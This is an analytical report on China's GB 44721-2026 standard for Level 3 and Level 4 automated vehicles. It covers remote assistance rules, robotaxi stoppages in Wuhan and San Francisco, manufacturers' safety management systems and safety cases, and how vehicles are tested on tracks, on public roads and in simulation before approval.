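The rule leaves some room for remote driving once a vehicle has stopped. Moving a stranded minibus 10 m into a side street at walking pace is much less dangerous than leaving it on a bend, and connection delays matter little at that speed. The BSI standard allows remote driving only under very limited conditions. Chinese cities have gone further. Shanghai's consultation draft of its new rules for test and demonstration vehicles required vehicles with no safety officer on board to have remote assistance and remote control, with a backup control link. Chongqing's regulation on intelligent and connected vehicles, in force since 1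 November 2026, expressly includes takeover by a safety officer through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

These local rules are compatible with the national standard as long as the vehicle can reach a safe stop without remote control. Letting a person move it afterwards does not make it less safe. But a manufacturer could not cite Shanghai's remote officers to excuse a system that fails to stop safely without them.

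### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

On 31 March 2026, during the comment period on the February draft, many Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck for more than an hour. Nobody was hurt, and the police's preliminary finding was a system failure.

That finding could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers, and the standard would treat these differently. If the cars' own computers failed, the rules on failures would apply, and the question would be why the backup did not take the cars out of traffic. If the network or a server failed, the rule on remote assistance would matter more, because cars that can drive themselves should not need a remote server to reach the kerb. Either way, stopping in a live lane falls short of the Level 4 goal of reaching a safe area clear of traffic.

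Waymo had a different problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that this was right. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

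The Chinese wording is harder to apply to the San Francisco case. The system performed the driving task throughout, and a request for confirmation at an unusual junction looks like permissible assistance. But a car that will not move until someone answers depends on that person in practice. An inspector who took the word "rely" seriously would ask how long the car waits in the junction for an answer and what it does if none comes.

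In both cases, many vehicles also failed at once, which an approval test of one vehicle does not reproduce. One robotaxi stopped in a lane inconveniences other drivers, but a hundred can close a ring road and delay ambulances and the recovery trucks that might clear it. The standard takes effect in July 2027, so it did not apply to either company at the time.

### How many people must be on duty

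City rules set the number of people who watch driverless test and demonstration vehicles. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 set a default of one remote safety officer per vehicle, but with approval an operator may use as few as one for every three vehicles. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, requires at least one officer for every three vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

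In normal operation, one officer can easily look after three vehicles. If each vehicle needs two minutes of help every two hours, the officer is busy 5 percent of the time, and when one vehicle needs help, there is only about a 3 percent chance that the officer is already helping another.

The number of vehicles per officer matters when requests arrive together, as in San Francisco. If all three of an officer's vehicles request help at once, the last waits four minutes for attention. With 30 vehicles per officer, the last would wait 58 minutes. A limit of three therefore protects against simultaneous requests, when average waiting times are misleading. But the wage cost is high, and operators will press for higher ratios as their fleets grow.

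Shanghai's consultation draft required the officers to have a driving licence for the type of vehicle, at least three years' driving experience, no record of drink- or drug-driving, and training on the remote control platform. It also expected them to be able to take control promptly in an emergency, which is closer to remote driving than to giving advice. An officer responsible for three vehicles cannot take control of two at once.

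In January 2025, the transport ministry's research academy was drafting operating rules for remote safety officers in robotaxi demonstrations. The rules were to be a standard of the China Communications and Transportation Association, and such standards are voluntary unless a permit or contract requires them.

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the vehicle. Shanghai's limit for sending staff is 15 minutes, down from two hours in the consultation draft, though staff may not have to arrive within that time. If they did, a van averaging 20 km/h in city traffic would have to start within 5 km of the vehicle. That is feasible for a single breakdown in a compact service area, but would not have been for a stoppage like Wuhan's, in which a few recovery crews would have had to reach cars all over the city.

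Shanghai's consultation draft also required an operator to suspend the activity immediately if someone was injured, an airbag went off or the event had a "social impact". The operator then had to report the event within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days. A mass stoppage without injuries could count as having a "social impact". The final measures still require operators to suspend the activity and report after specified serious crashes or events.

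### Should Level 4 have had more detailed rules?

Sidley noted that the Level 3 rules are detailed while the Level 4 rules are brief. This is partly because the drafters had more existing rules to copy for Level 3. UN Regulation 157 already supplied figures for lane keeping and takeover requests, and expressways are much the same in every city. Level 4 covers a robotaxi in a crowded city centre, a minibus on a fixed route and a lorry on a motorway at night, and a detection distance that suited the lorry would be pointless for the minibus.

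Counterpoint Research's *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that the standard implicitly treats Level 3 as a technology for private cars and Level 4 as one for commercial operations. A private owner may never service the sensors or read the manual, so the car has to cope with careless use. A robotaxi company has trained staff, and a city can withdraw the company's permit.

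This argument is weaker than it looks because the standard covers any car, bus or truck with a Level 4 system, whoever owns it. If a manufacturer sells a Level 4 car to a family, there may be no control room, no recovery crew and no operating permit for a city to withdraw. The product rules would then have to cover what local rules cover for fleets.

Although the Level 4 provisions are brief, Hong Kong China News Agency reported that the final standard has more detailed technical requirements than the UN's global regulation at both levels. China Services Info's *ADS rules in place with key Chinese input* attributed the extra detail to China's complex traffic and varied driving scenarios. Both accounts can be consistent with Sidley's, since the UN text sets few specific requirements.

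The EU regulation sets numerical requirements for how driverless vehicles handle cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. China could have done the same for Level 4 vehicles in towns, where the most vulnerable road users are.

The case for leaving out figures is strongest for driving behaviour, because the right speed or gap depends so much on the vehicle and the street. It is much weaker for remote assistance, because any driverless vehicle may have to wait in a live lane for an answer or may lose its connection. A regulator could limit how long the vehicle waits, and how long a connection can be silent before the vehicle must treat it as lost, without dictating the vehicle's design.

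## The manufacturer's safety management system and safety case

A laboratory can test in a few days whether a robotaxi gives way to an ambulance, or whether a Level 3 car allows its driver ten seconds to take over, but it has no practical way to test how the same software will handle everything else on the road.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a sofa in the fast lane or a horse on the hard shoulder, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million km on average. Test cars driving a total of one million km would probably meet only about 950 of these kinds. After launch, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 km a year would meet each kind about 150 times a year.

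The software also changes after sale, while the laboratory's results apply to the version it tested. An update that makes a car respond more smoothly when other vehicles cut in may make it slower to brake for a stationary vehicle.

GB 44721-2026 regulates the manufacturer as well as the car. Chapter 6 requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, the organisation and procedures that control safety from design to use on the road. Appendix D sets out the contents of the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that a particular system is as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Inspectors examine both before approval.

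### The safety management system

The system has four parts: safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. They must cover design, development, production and deployment, according to the ministry's August statement, which Webull carried in translation. Aviation has long used a similar structure, though its fourth part is "promotion", meaning training and communication. The UN framework also requires a safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026).

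The entries below are examples of the work in each part, not clauses of the standard.

| Part | Design | Production | Use on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A named executive can postpone a launch | Plant managers can halt the line over a safety defect | Someone on call can switch a function off across the fleet |
| Risk management | Engineers list hazards and decide how to control each one | They work out how far out of line a camera may be | Staff look for hazards that nobody listed, such as a new type of delivery vehicle |
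| Assurance | Tests show whether the controls work | Workers measure the sensor alignment of each car | The company tracks hard braking, missed takeover requests and crashes |
| Improvement | Lessons from older models go into the hazard list | Repeated defects lead to a change in the process | Each incident leads to a fix and to a review of why earlier checks missed the problem |

Uber had no safety management system when one of its test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Arizona in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the company's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the causes. The car's software did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings, which a routine hazard review should have caught. The board recommended that Uber complete a safety management system with the four parts used in aviation.

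*智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, the guide to China's pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, gives an idea of the staff officials expect manufacturers to have. It requires full-time teams for functional safety, safety of the intended functionality, cybersecurity and data security, and software updates, in addition to the engineers who design and test the system. According to the ministry's statement on the new standard, manufacturers must also have enough facilities to run their own simulation, track and road tests.

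Some hazards arise only in the factory. If a worker fits a forward camera half a degree out of line, an object 130 m ahead appears 1.1 m to one side of its true position. A lorry parked on the hard shoulder could then seem to be partly in the car's lane, or one in the lane could seem partly outside it.

Suppliers are harder to control. Xiao and Ge list supply chain risk among the matters the management system must cover. For example, a supplier might change the coating on a camera lens so that the camera still meets its specification but flares more in oncoming headlights. The carmaker's night test results would then no longer apply to the cars it is building. The carmaker needs a contract that requires the supplier to report such changes, and engineers who can tell which ones matter.

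The pilot guide takes the same approach. It requires a carmaker to understand the boundaries and interfaces between the perception, decision and control systems, and to keep a database of who makes each one and how it performs. This is demanding for a small carmaker that buys a complete driving system from a technology company. The supplier may want to keep its software secret, but the carmaker is responsible for the safety of the whole vehicle.

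### Updates and incidents

The management system must also cover the response to accidents and over-the-air updates, which the manufacturer sends to cars through the mobile network. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, governs how manufacturers manage software updates in general.

It is sensible to release an update to a few cars first. Suppose a new version brakes hard for no reason once every 100,000 km. If 1,000 cars receive it and each drives 40 km a day, the manufacturer can expect about three false stops in the first week and has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one. If all 100,000 cars receive it on the first day, there will be about 280 false stops that week, some of them in front of closely following lorries.

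A staged release reliably reveals only fairly common faults. If the new version causes a crash once every 10 million km, the same 1,000 cars have only a 3 percent chance of revealing it in a week. For rare faults, the manufacturer has to work out what the change could affect and test that before release.

Incidents give information that no test programme can supply, and near misses are more useful than crashes because there are more of them. If a car stops a metre short of a fallen tree, a company with a good management system would improve the detection of trees, but it would also search its records for similar late stops and ask why its engineers had not listed fallen trees as a hazard. GB/T 48140-2026, a recommended standard on managing the quality and defects of vehicle software, took effect on 1 December 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

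A company can follow every procedure in its safety management system and still misjudge how its cameras perform in rain. Critics of such systems argue that they produce well-documented procedures but not necessarily safe products. The standard therefore also requires a safety argument for each driving system.

### What the safety case contains

According to Sidley, the appendix in the February draft requires a description of the system's functions, its architecture, a safety concept, hazard identification, verification and validation, and a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. It also sets documentation requirements.

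These parts build on one another. The description of functions covers what the system does and under which conditions, for instance that it drives on urban expressways at up to 100 km/h. The architecture shows which sensors, computers and actuators the system uses and how they connect. Engineers can use both to identify what could go wrong. The safety concept explains how the design controls each hazard, for example with a second computer that can stop the car if the first fails.

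Verification shows that the system meets its specification, for example that it detects a lorry at 130 m. Validation shows that the specification itself is good enough for real roads, including whether 130 m is far enough. If the engineers specified too short a distance, the system can pass verification but fail validation.

The safety case connects this material through claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that the manufacturer wants others to accept, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles". The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, an inspector would have to guess what the test results were supposed to prove.

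Internet Info Agency reported that the approval draft requires manufacturers to state the conditions in which the system achieves its capabilities, how they verified those capabilities, and what reduces the risk if the system fails. Simulation, track and road results must jointly support the safety claims and cover enough scenarios in enough depth. Simulated results must also agree with those from real vehicles. A manufacturer could show this by running the same braking test in simulation and on a real car, then comparing where the car stops.

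ISO/TS 5083, an international guide, gives more detailed advice on design, verification, validation and the period after launch for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, whereas the Chinese standard applies to new models regardless of when their development began.

### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Engineers divide hazards into two groups because they need different remedies. *Functional safety* deals with faults, such as a burnt-out chip, a loose cable or a programming error that crashes the computer. *Safety of the intended functionality* deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the design isn't good enough for the situation or people misuse it in ways the manufacturer could have foreseen. China has a recommended standard for each, GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267, and plans another that applies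 both approaches to automated driving systems.

The Arizona crash belongs mainly to the second group, and better cables and a spare computer would have made no difference. Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

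For faults, the car industry ranks hazards by *automotive safety integrity level*, from A, the least demanding, to D. The method comes from the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers score how badly people could be hurt (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (1 to 3). The standard sets out the result in a table, which is equivalent to adding the scores:

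| Total score | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management is enough |

A fault that stops the system from braking on an expressway could cause fatal injuries (3), and the car brakes on almost every trip (4). With Level 2 assistance, a driver who is watching the road has a fair chance of braking in time (2), so the total is 9, which gives level C. At Level 3 the driver may be reading (3), so the same fault scores 10, which gives level D. Higher levels require more rigorous design and testing. The usual target at level D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

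The appendix in the February draft sorts hazard scenarios by these levels, according to Sidley. This is useful for faults but could mislead readers about hazards that arise without one. A camera with level D electronics may have no fault and still fail to distinguish a grey lorry from a grey sky.

For hazards that can arise without a fault, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun or a wet road that reflects headlights. The China Society of Automotive Engineers published a method for analysing these conditions in perception systems in 2023. Engineers can test known conditions and fix the weaknesses they expose. They have to search for unknown conditions by driving, running simulations and studying other companies' crashes, and they have no score for judging when they have searched long enough.

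### An illustration: a stationary lorry beyond a bend at night

This example and its figures are invented. A Level 3 car is driving at 100 km/h in the left lane of an expressway at night, on a left-hand bend with a 500 m radius. Further around the bend, a lorry has broken down in the same lane with its lights off. The central barrier and its anti-glare screen block the view across the inside of the bend.

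On a bend of radius *R*, the car can see about √(8*Rm*) along its lane, where *m* is the sideways distance from the middle of the lane to the obstruction. Here *m* is 2.5 m, so the lorry comes into view at about 100 m. A car that starts to brake after half a second and slows at 5 m/s² needs 91 m to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 110 m and would hit the lorry at about 33 km/h.

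The safety case might deal with the hazard like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a stationary lorry that the bend hid until late. |
| Claim | On any bend within its operating conditions, the car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see along its lane. |
| Argument | The system measures that distance, detects an unlit lorry anywhere within it, starts braking within half a second, and limits its speed to suit the grip of the road. If it does all of these, the car stops in time. |
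| Evidence | Surveys of sight lines on real bends; 300 night trials on a track without a missed lorry; brake tests on dry and wet roads; simulations of other bends and speeds; tests in which engineers disable a sensor or computer on the bend. |
| Remaining doubt | Lorries unlike those in the trials; wet roads that the system takes for dry; headlight glare that the simulation reproduces badly. |

Breaking the claim down this way shows where it is weak. The brake tests are probably sound, since engineers can repeat them cheaply and the physics of braking is predictable. Detection of unlit lorries is less certain. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a miss show with 95 percent confidence only that the system misses fewer than 1 percent of lorries like those in the trials.

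That may not be enough. If each car meets such a lorry once in ten years, a fleet of 100,000 cars has 10,000 encounters a year, and a miss rate of 1 percent would mean 100 crashes a year.

The manufacturer could add a second sensor of a different type. If each sensor misses 1 percent of lorries and their misses are independent, both miss only one lorry in 10,000, or about one crash a year. But if one lorry in 500 is invisible to both, perhaps because it has a dark, low trailer standing at an angle, the fleet would have at least 20 crashes a year, however well each sensor detected other lorries. The independence assumption therefore matters more than another hundred trials with ordinary lorries, and the safety case should include separate evidence for it.

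If the doubt remains, the manufacturer has the cheaper option of lowering the speed limit in the software for night driving on tight bends, or excluding such bends from the operating conditions.

### When one learned model does the driving

The lorry argument depends on examining detection, reaction and braking separately. This suits a modular system, in which one program detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans the car's path. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative, a system that generates a motion plan from raw sensor input without treating detection and prediction as separate tasks. Engineers can then optimise perception and planning together, which should help because the system learns to perceive what matters for driving.

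A purely end-to-end system also removes the points where an engineer would normally take measurements. With a modular system, a tester can record that the car detected the lorry at 96 m, but here the tester sees only that the car began to slow down. It might have responded to the lorry, or to a warning triangle that stood behind the lorry in most of the training examples. Chen and colleagues call this problem causal confusion. A car that had learned to brake for the triangle could pass all 300 trials if the test staff always put one out, as Chinese traffic law requires after a breakdown.

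Some models also display the objects they have detected, but that does not prove their driving depends on those detections. A model might display the lorry and still plan a path through it.

Updates to a single model are also harder to justify. An engineer who improves the lorry detector in a modular system can often show that the braking software has not changed, and reuse the old evidence for it. Retraining a single model can alter its behaviour in any situation, so a fix for lorries might affect how the car passes cyclists. In principle the manufacturer has to repeat all its behavioural tests after each retraining, which is possible with good enough simulation.

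A common answer is to put a simpler, conventional program between the model and the brakes. It checks each planned path and overrides the model if the path leads into an obstacle. The safety case can then rest largely on the checker, which engineers can analyse piece by piece. But the checker also has to detect the dark trailer, so the detection problem remains in the checker. The difference from modular systems is one of degree, because most of those also use learned models to detect objects.

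In November 2026 the subcommittee that drafted GB 44721-2026 published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, one covers developing end-to-end models and another covers testing driving systems built on them. The other four cover technical requirements and test methods for AI driving systems, risk assessment and governance, information security, and data security. Comments are due by 10 December. In July the same subcommittee had approved three broader guides, including one on assessing large language models for cars, as SESEC's *New National Guidelines Set Framework for Automotive AI and Electric Vehicles* (2026) reported.

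Separate guides for development and testing make sense for these models because, if testers can't look inside a model, they need to know more about how its developers made it, including which situations the training data contained and whether they kept the test scenarios out of it. The drafts carry the prefix GB/Z, which marks guiding technical documents that impose no approval requirements of their own. Still, a manufacturer could cite a finished guide in its safety case, and a manufacturer that ignored the guide might have to explain why.

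### How a safety case can go wrong

Safety cases are older than automated driving. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Developers of automated vehicles adopted them because no single test can show whether a car is safe enough. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, makes this point about its own framework, which it uses to keep reviewing its evidence and to explain its reasoning to partners, regulators and the public. 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021) presented the framework to Chinese readers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, is a guide for developers on building safety cases.

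The format's main advantage is that it exposes assumptions. In the lorry example, anyone who reads the argument can ask whether the two sensors fail independently, a question that a table of 300 passed tests would not prompt.

A safety case can be biased because the people writing it know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe.

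The best-known example is the British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

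Carmakers face the same temptation, because the company that writes the safety case also wants to sell the car. A safety case can mislead even if nobody lies. For example, a test team that hires lorries from the depot next door may get 300 clean white trailers with reflective tape and truthfully report that the system detected every one, without having tested it on dirty trailers or trailers without tape.

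Nimrod is one case, and little published research compares accident rates with and without safety cases, so it's hard to say how much good safety cases do on average. But a manufacturer can address the problem by having a separate team try to disprove the claims and rewarding it when it succeeds. In the lorry example, that team would look for the dirtiest, darkest and most oddly shaped trailers it could find.

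The manufacturer can also decide before launch which results would count against its safety case. If the safety case assumes that the sensors together miss one lorry in 10,000, the fleet should have about one miss a year. If that assumption were true, the probability of five or more misses in a year would be only about 0.4 percent. A manufacturer that had set this limit in advance would have to reopen the safety case if the fleet had five or more misses in a year.

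## How a vehicle is checked and approved

Before a new model can go on sale, outside assessors must review the manufacturer's safety management system and safety case. An independent body must also run confirmation tests to check a sample of the manufacturer's claims.

The documents cover situations that nobody can test, and the tests can reveal brakes that perform worse than documented. The European Union says it requires documentation from manufacturers in addition to tests because automated driving systems are complex.

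Third-party testing bodies carry out the confirmation tests, according to the ministry's August statement, which Zhitong Finance published in translation. The statement doesn't specify who carries out the two reviews. The ministry will enforce the standard through type approval, so it makes the final decision. A manufacturer also needs a China Compulsory Certificate (the CCC mark) before it sells or imports a vehicle, according to Sidley.

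### The two reviews

Suppose a carmaker seeks approval for the Level 3 car from the lorry example, which drives itself on expressways at up to 100 km/h. In the first review, the company must show that its safety management system works in practice. It might submit its procedures, incident records and details of its test facilities. A good reviewer would pick one event, such as a test car braking late in the rain, and find out who heard about it, what they changed and whether anyone checked that the change worked.

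In the second review, the reviewers examine the safety case. For the claim that the car stops for unlit lorries, they might check that the 300 night trials used the same camera and software as the car the company wants to sell.

According to the ministry, these reviews assess whether the company's capabilities and its safety case are complete and robust. Reviewers can judge completeness fairly easily, for example by checking that the safety case includes a hazard analysis, but robustness is a matter of opinion, and the ministry's statement gives no pass mark for it. The statement also mentions no partial or conditional pass, so a manufacturer whose safety case falls short presumably has to improve it or give up on the model.

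### On the track

The testing bodies carry out the confirmation tests under three recommended standards. The track standard is GB/T 41798-2022, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2022). It has 30 scenarios in six groups, plus tests of driver takeover and of the minimal risk manoeuvre:

| Group | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and signals | 6 | Speed limits, traffic lights, expressway lane signals |
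| Roads and obstacles | 9 | Tunnels, toll stations, roadworks, a car partly blocking the lane |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 3 | A pedestrian on a crossing, a cyclist in the same lane |
| Surrounding vehicles | 5 | Cut-ins, an oncoming car using the test car's lane |
| Emergencies | 4 | A pedestrian stepping out, the car ahead braking hard |
| Stopping places | 3 | Bus stops |

The laboratory chooses the scenarios that match where the system is designed to drive, so an expressway function can skip the bus stops.

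The vehicle must pass each test three times out of three, according to *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2024), by Feng, Wang and colleagues at a vehicle-testing institute in Beijing. It also fails if it drives over a solid line, breaks the speed rules for that stretch of road, ignores lane-direction markings, uses its lights wrongly or hits road infrastructure. The software and hardware must stay the same throughout, so a manufacturer can't patch a fault during testing.

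The traffic-light scenario works as follows:

1. Technicians record the software and hardware versions. They fit instruments that log the car's movement at least 50 times a second and its position to within 10 cm.
2. The car drives itself to a junction nine times. It goes straight on three times, turns left three times and turns right three times. Each set of three includes at least one red light and one green.
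3. If the light is red and the car is going straight on or left, it must stop with no part of its body over the stop line and its front no more than 2 m short of it.
4. When the light turns green, the car must start moving within 3 seconds. Buses and lorries may stop up to 4 m short and take 5 seconds.
5. When turning right, the car must pass through the junction into the correct lane without stopping, even on red. Chinese law allows drivers to turn right on red if they don't obstruct others.

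The red-light scenario checks competent driving quite strictly. A car that stops 2.5 m short of the stop line fails, even though it has endangered nobody. But a car may have to stop at only two red lights, one when going straight on and one when turning left, so the scenario gives little evidence of how reliably the car stops at red lights.

In the takeover test, the driver intervenes on a long straight road, and the system must hand over control and not switch itself back on. In the minimal risk manoeuvre test, the laboratory waits for the car to signal, in any of nine scenarios, that it has left its operating range. The driver then does nothing, and the car must not hit the target. The laboratory needs further tests to confirm that a Level 3 car can reach the side of the road, as GB 44721-2026 requires, because a car can avoid the target without showing this.

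Feng and colleagues identify several gaps in the track standard. It specifies concrete or asphalt with good grip and has no requirements for gravel, mud, rain-soaked or snowy surfaces. The test targets are ordinary cars, bicycles and motorcycles, which leaves out the cattle and sheep that a car may meet on a country road. The methods for testing at night and in bad weather are in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. The fictional lorry's manufacturer was least sure about dark trailers and wet roads, and a daytime test on dry asphalt would miss both.

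They also object that the test records leave out the distance between the car and the people or vehicles around it. A car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm gets the same pass as one that leaves 2 m. A laboratory could calculate the distance from the position data it has to collect, so recording it would take little extra work.

Manufacturers also know the scenarios in advance. They can tune a car to the published junction and the standard dummy without improving how it handles other junctions or people in bulky coats. Laboratories could counter this by varying details without warning, such as the dummy's clothes or the moment it steps out.

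A scripted test is also harder to run on a car that sets its own speed. If the laboratory plans for a pedestrian to step out when the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a cautious system may already have slowed to 35 km/h. Slowing down is good driving, but it means the laboratory tests an easier emergency than it planned.

### On public roads

GB/T 44719-2024 covers tests in real traffic, where other road users behave unscripted. A week on public roads can reveal problems that three runs past a dummy would not, such as a car hesitating so long at junctions that drivers behind overtake it dangerously.

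Road tests are good at exposing frequent problems but bad at exposing rare ones. If a safety driver has to take over once every 200 km on average, the car has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 1,000 km without a takeover. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, generally requires 15,000 km of local road testing before a vehicle configuration can first run with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. By the rule of three, completing that distance without a crash would show with 95 percent confidence only that the system crashes less than once every 5,000 km, a rate that would mean two or three crashes a year for a human driver.

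Road results also depend on what each car happens to encounter, such as heavy rain or a broken-down lorry. A laboratory therefore can't fairly compare two cars, or repeat the exact situation in which one of them failed.

A proposed amendment to the road-test standard is open for public consultation. It would take effect on 1 July 2027, the same day as GB 44721-2026, so companies preparing applications now can't be sure which version of the road-test standard will apply to their cars.

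### In simulation

GB/T 47025-2026, in force since 28 January 2026, is China's first national standard for testing automated driving in simulation. It deals with the test procedure and the credibility of the simulation tools, and is meant to find risks that road tests could never cover completely.

Simulation can cover many more test cases than a track. To study cut-ins, an engineer might combine ten speeds, ten gaps, ten closing speeds and five lateral speeds, each on a wet road and a dry one, for a total of 10,000 runs. At five minutes a run, these would take about five weeks of continuous driving on a track. A group of computers could finish them in hours, and nobody would get hurt if the car crashed.

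A simulated car's stopping distance depends on how the programmers modelled its brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², but the model assumes it brakes 5 percent harder. The simulated car stops in about 87 m and the real one in about 91 m. If a stationary lorry is 89 m away, the simulated car stops in time, but the real car hits the lorry at about 15 km/h.

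The approval draft requires simulated results to agree with those from real vehicles, and Sidley found extra requirements for simulation in the February draft. A manufacturer can establish this agreement in stages. Engineers first compare the simulated brakes, tyres, cameras and radar individually with measurements from real ones. They then run the same complete scenarios in simulation and on a track, and compare when the car detects the hazard, when it brakes and where it stops.

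The comparison should include scenarios that the engineers did not use to adjust the simulation. Otherwise they may have tuned it to match 20 track runs without making it better at predicting a new one. The accuracy required depends on what the manufacturer wants to prove. An error of 4 m in stopping distance hardly matters if the car stops 20 m short of the lorry in the simulation, but if it stops only 2 m short, the real car could hit the lorry.

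A simulation is also credible only within the range of conditions where it has been shown to match reality. One that matches real braking between 40 and 100 km/h on dry roads may be wrong at 120 km/h on wet roads. Sensors are usually harder to model than brakes, because the program has to reproduce effects such as headlights scattering on a dirty lens or radar bouncing around a tunnel. Other road users may be even harder to model, and if simulated drivers always make room, merging will look safer than it is.

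China is preparing a four-part series of more detailed, non-binding guidance on simulation engineering, covering the tools, how to assess their credibility and how to run the tests. Even with such guidance, a simulation can't reveal a hazard that nobody put into it.

### What a small number of tests can establish

Passing a scenario three times out of three is weak evidence that a system handles it reliably. A system that fails one run in ten still has a 73 percent chance of passing all three. At 95 percent confidence, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63 percent.

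The whole track programme is harder to pass. The table is based on the assumptions that a vehicle runs each of the 30 scenarios three times, that it is equally likely to fail in any of them, and that the runs are independent.

| How often the system fails a run | Chance of passing one scenario | Chance of passing all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 40% |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 1% |
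| 1 in 10 | 73% | less than 0.01% |

The tests should therefore keep generally unreliable systems off the market. They are much less likely to catch a system that drives well except in one kind of situation. They also can't distinguish a system that fails once in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian from one that fails once in ten million, even though in a large fleet the first would cause frequent deaths and the second very rare ones.

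Feng and colleagues conclude that the track standard cannot guarantee that a vehicle will handle all complex traffic, because nobody can list every scenario. The rest of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer's own tests and the argument in its safety case.

Retests could weaken the checks further. A system that fails one run in 100 has a 40 percent chance of passing the full track programme on the first attempt, but a 79 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Before allowing a second attempt, a laboratory should require the manufacturer to find and fix the cause of the failure.

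Confirmation tests are more useful as spot checks on the safety case. If a safety case makes 500 testable claims and ten are false, a laboratory that tests 25 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If it tests 100, the chance is about 90 percent. A manufacturer that can't predict which claims the laboratory will test has good reason to make sure all of them are true. This works only if the laboratory chooses the claims, and if finding a false one leads the reviewers to look again at the others.

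### How much depends on the reviewers and laboratories

Sidley's objection about vague wording applies most strongly to the two reviews, because the track tests have numbers. One reviewer might accept 300 night trials as proof that the car detects unlit lorries, while another might ask for 3,000. Both could defend their decisions as judgements of what is "sufficient".

Some discretion is unavoidable, but the authorities could make their decisions more predictable by publishing worked examples and the reasons for refusals, with trade secrets removed. The ministry could do this when it explains the standard to industry and improves the supporting test methods, as it has promised.

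Reviewers also know less about the system than the applicant. A carmaker may have hundreds of engineers who have worked on it for years, while reviewers may have a few weeks to find the weak point in the carmaker's argument. Reviewers who lack time or expertise will tend to check whether the documents are complete, because that is easier than checking whether they are correct.

The ministry calls the laboratories third parties, but its statement does not specify who appoints or pays them, which affects how independent they are. If manufacturers choose and pay them, as is common in product testing, a laboratory that fails many cars may lose customers to one that fails fewer. Assigning laboratories at random and paying them through a common fund would remove most of the incentive to be lenient.

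Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, is chief engineer of a standardisation institute that belongs to the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, a state-owned group that also runs vehicle-testing laboratories. The state owns several of the largest carmakers too. These ties may make it hard for a laboratory to fail a flagship model from another state company, or to publicise defects in a test that its own group designed. This doesn't mean that a laboratory would pass an unsafe car, and people who helped write a test probably understand it well.

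Checks after approval can offset some of these weaknesses. In August 2026 four government agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign to check whether production vehicles match what the authorities approved. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the campaign explicitly covers whether manufacturers have adequately tested their automated driving functions. In October the same agencies proposed stricter rules for testing during development, including the validation of software functions. Inspectors who buy cars from ordinary dealers can also catch manufacturers that sent specially prepared cars to the laboratory.

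### When a changed car counts as a new type

Approval applies to a type of vehicle, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the checks for every car it builds. Chapter 10 sets the criteria for deciding whether two vehicles are of the same type. Internet Info Agency reported that the assessment in the approval draft covers the system's software, perception system, driving functions, design operating conditions and minimal risk strategy.

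On that basis, a new paint colour should not affect the approval. Replacing the forward camera changes the perception system, and raising the top speed from 100 to 120 km/h changes the operating conditions. Either change could invalidate evidence in the safety case, which is a good reason to make the manufacturer return to the authorities.

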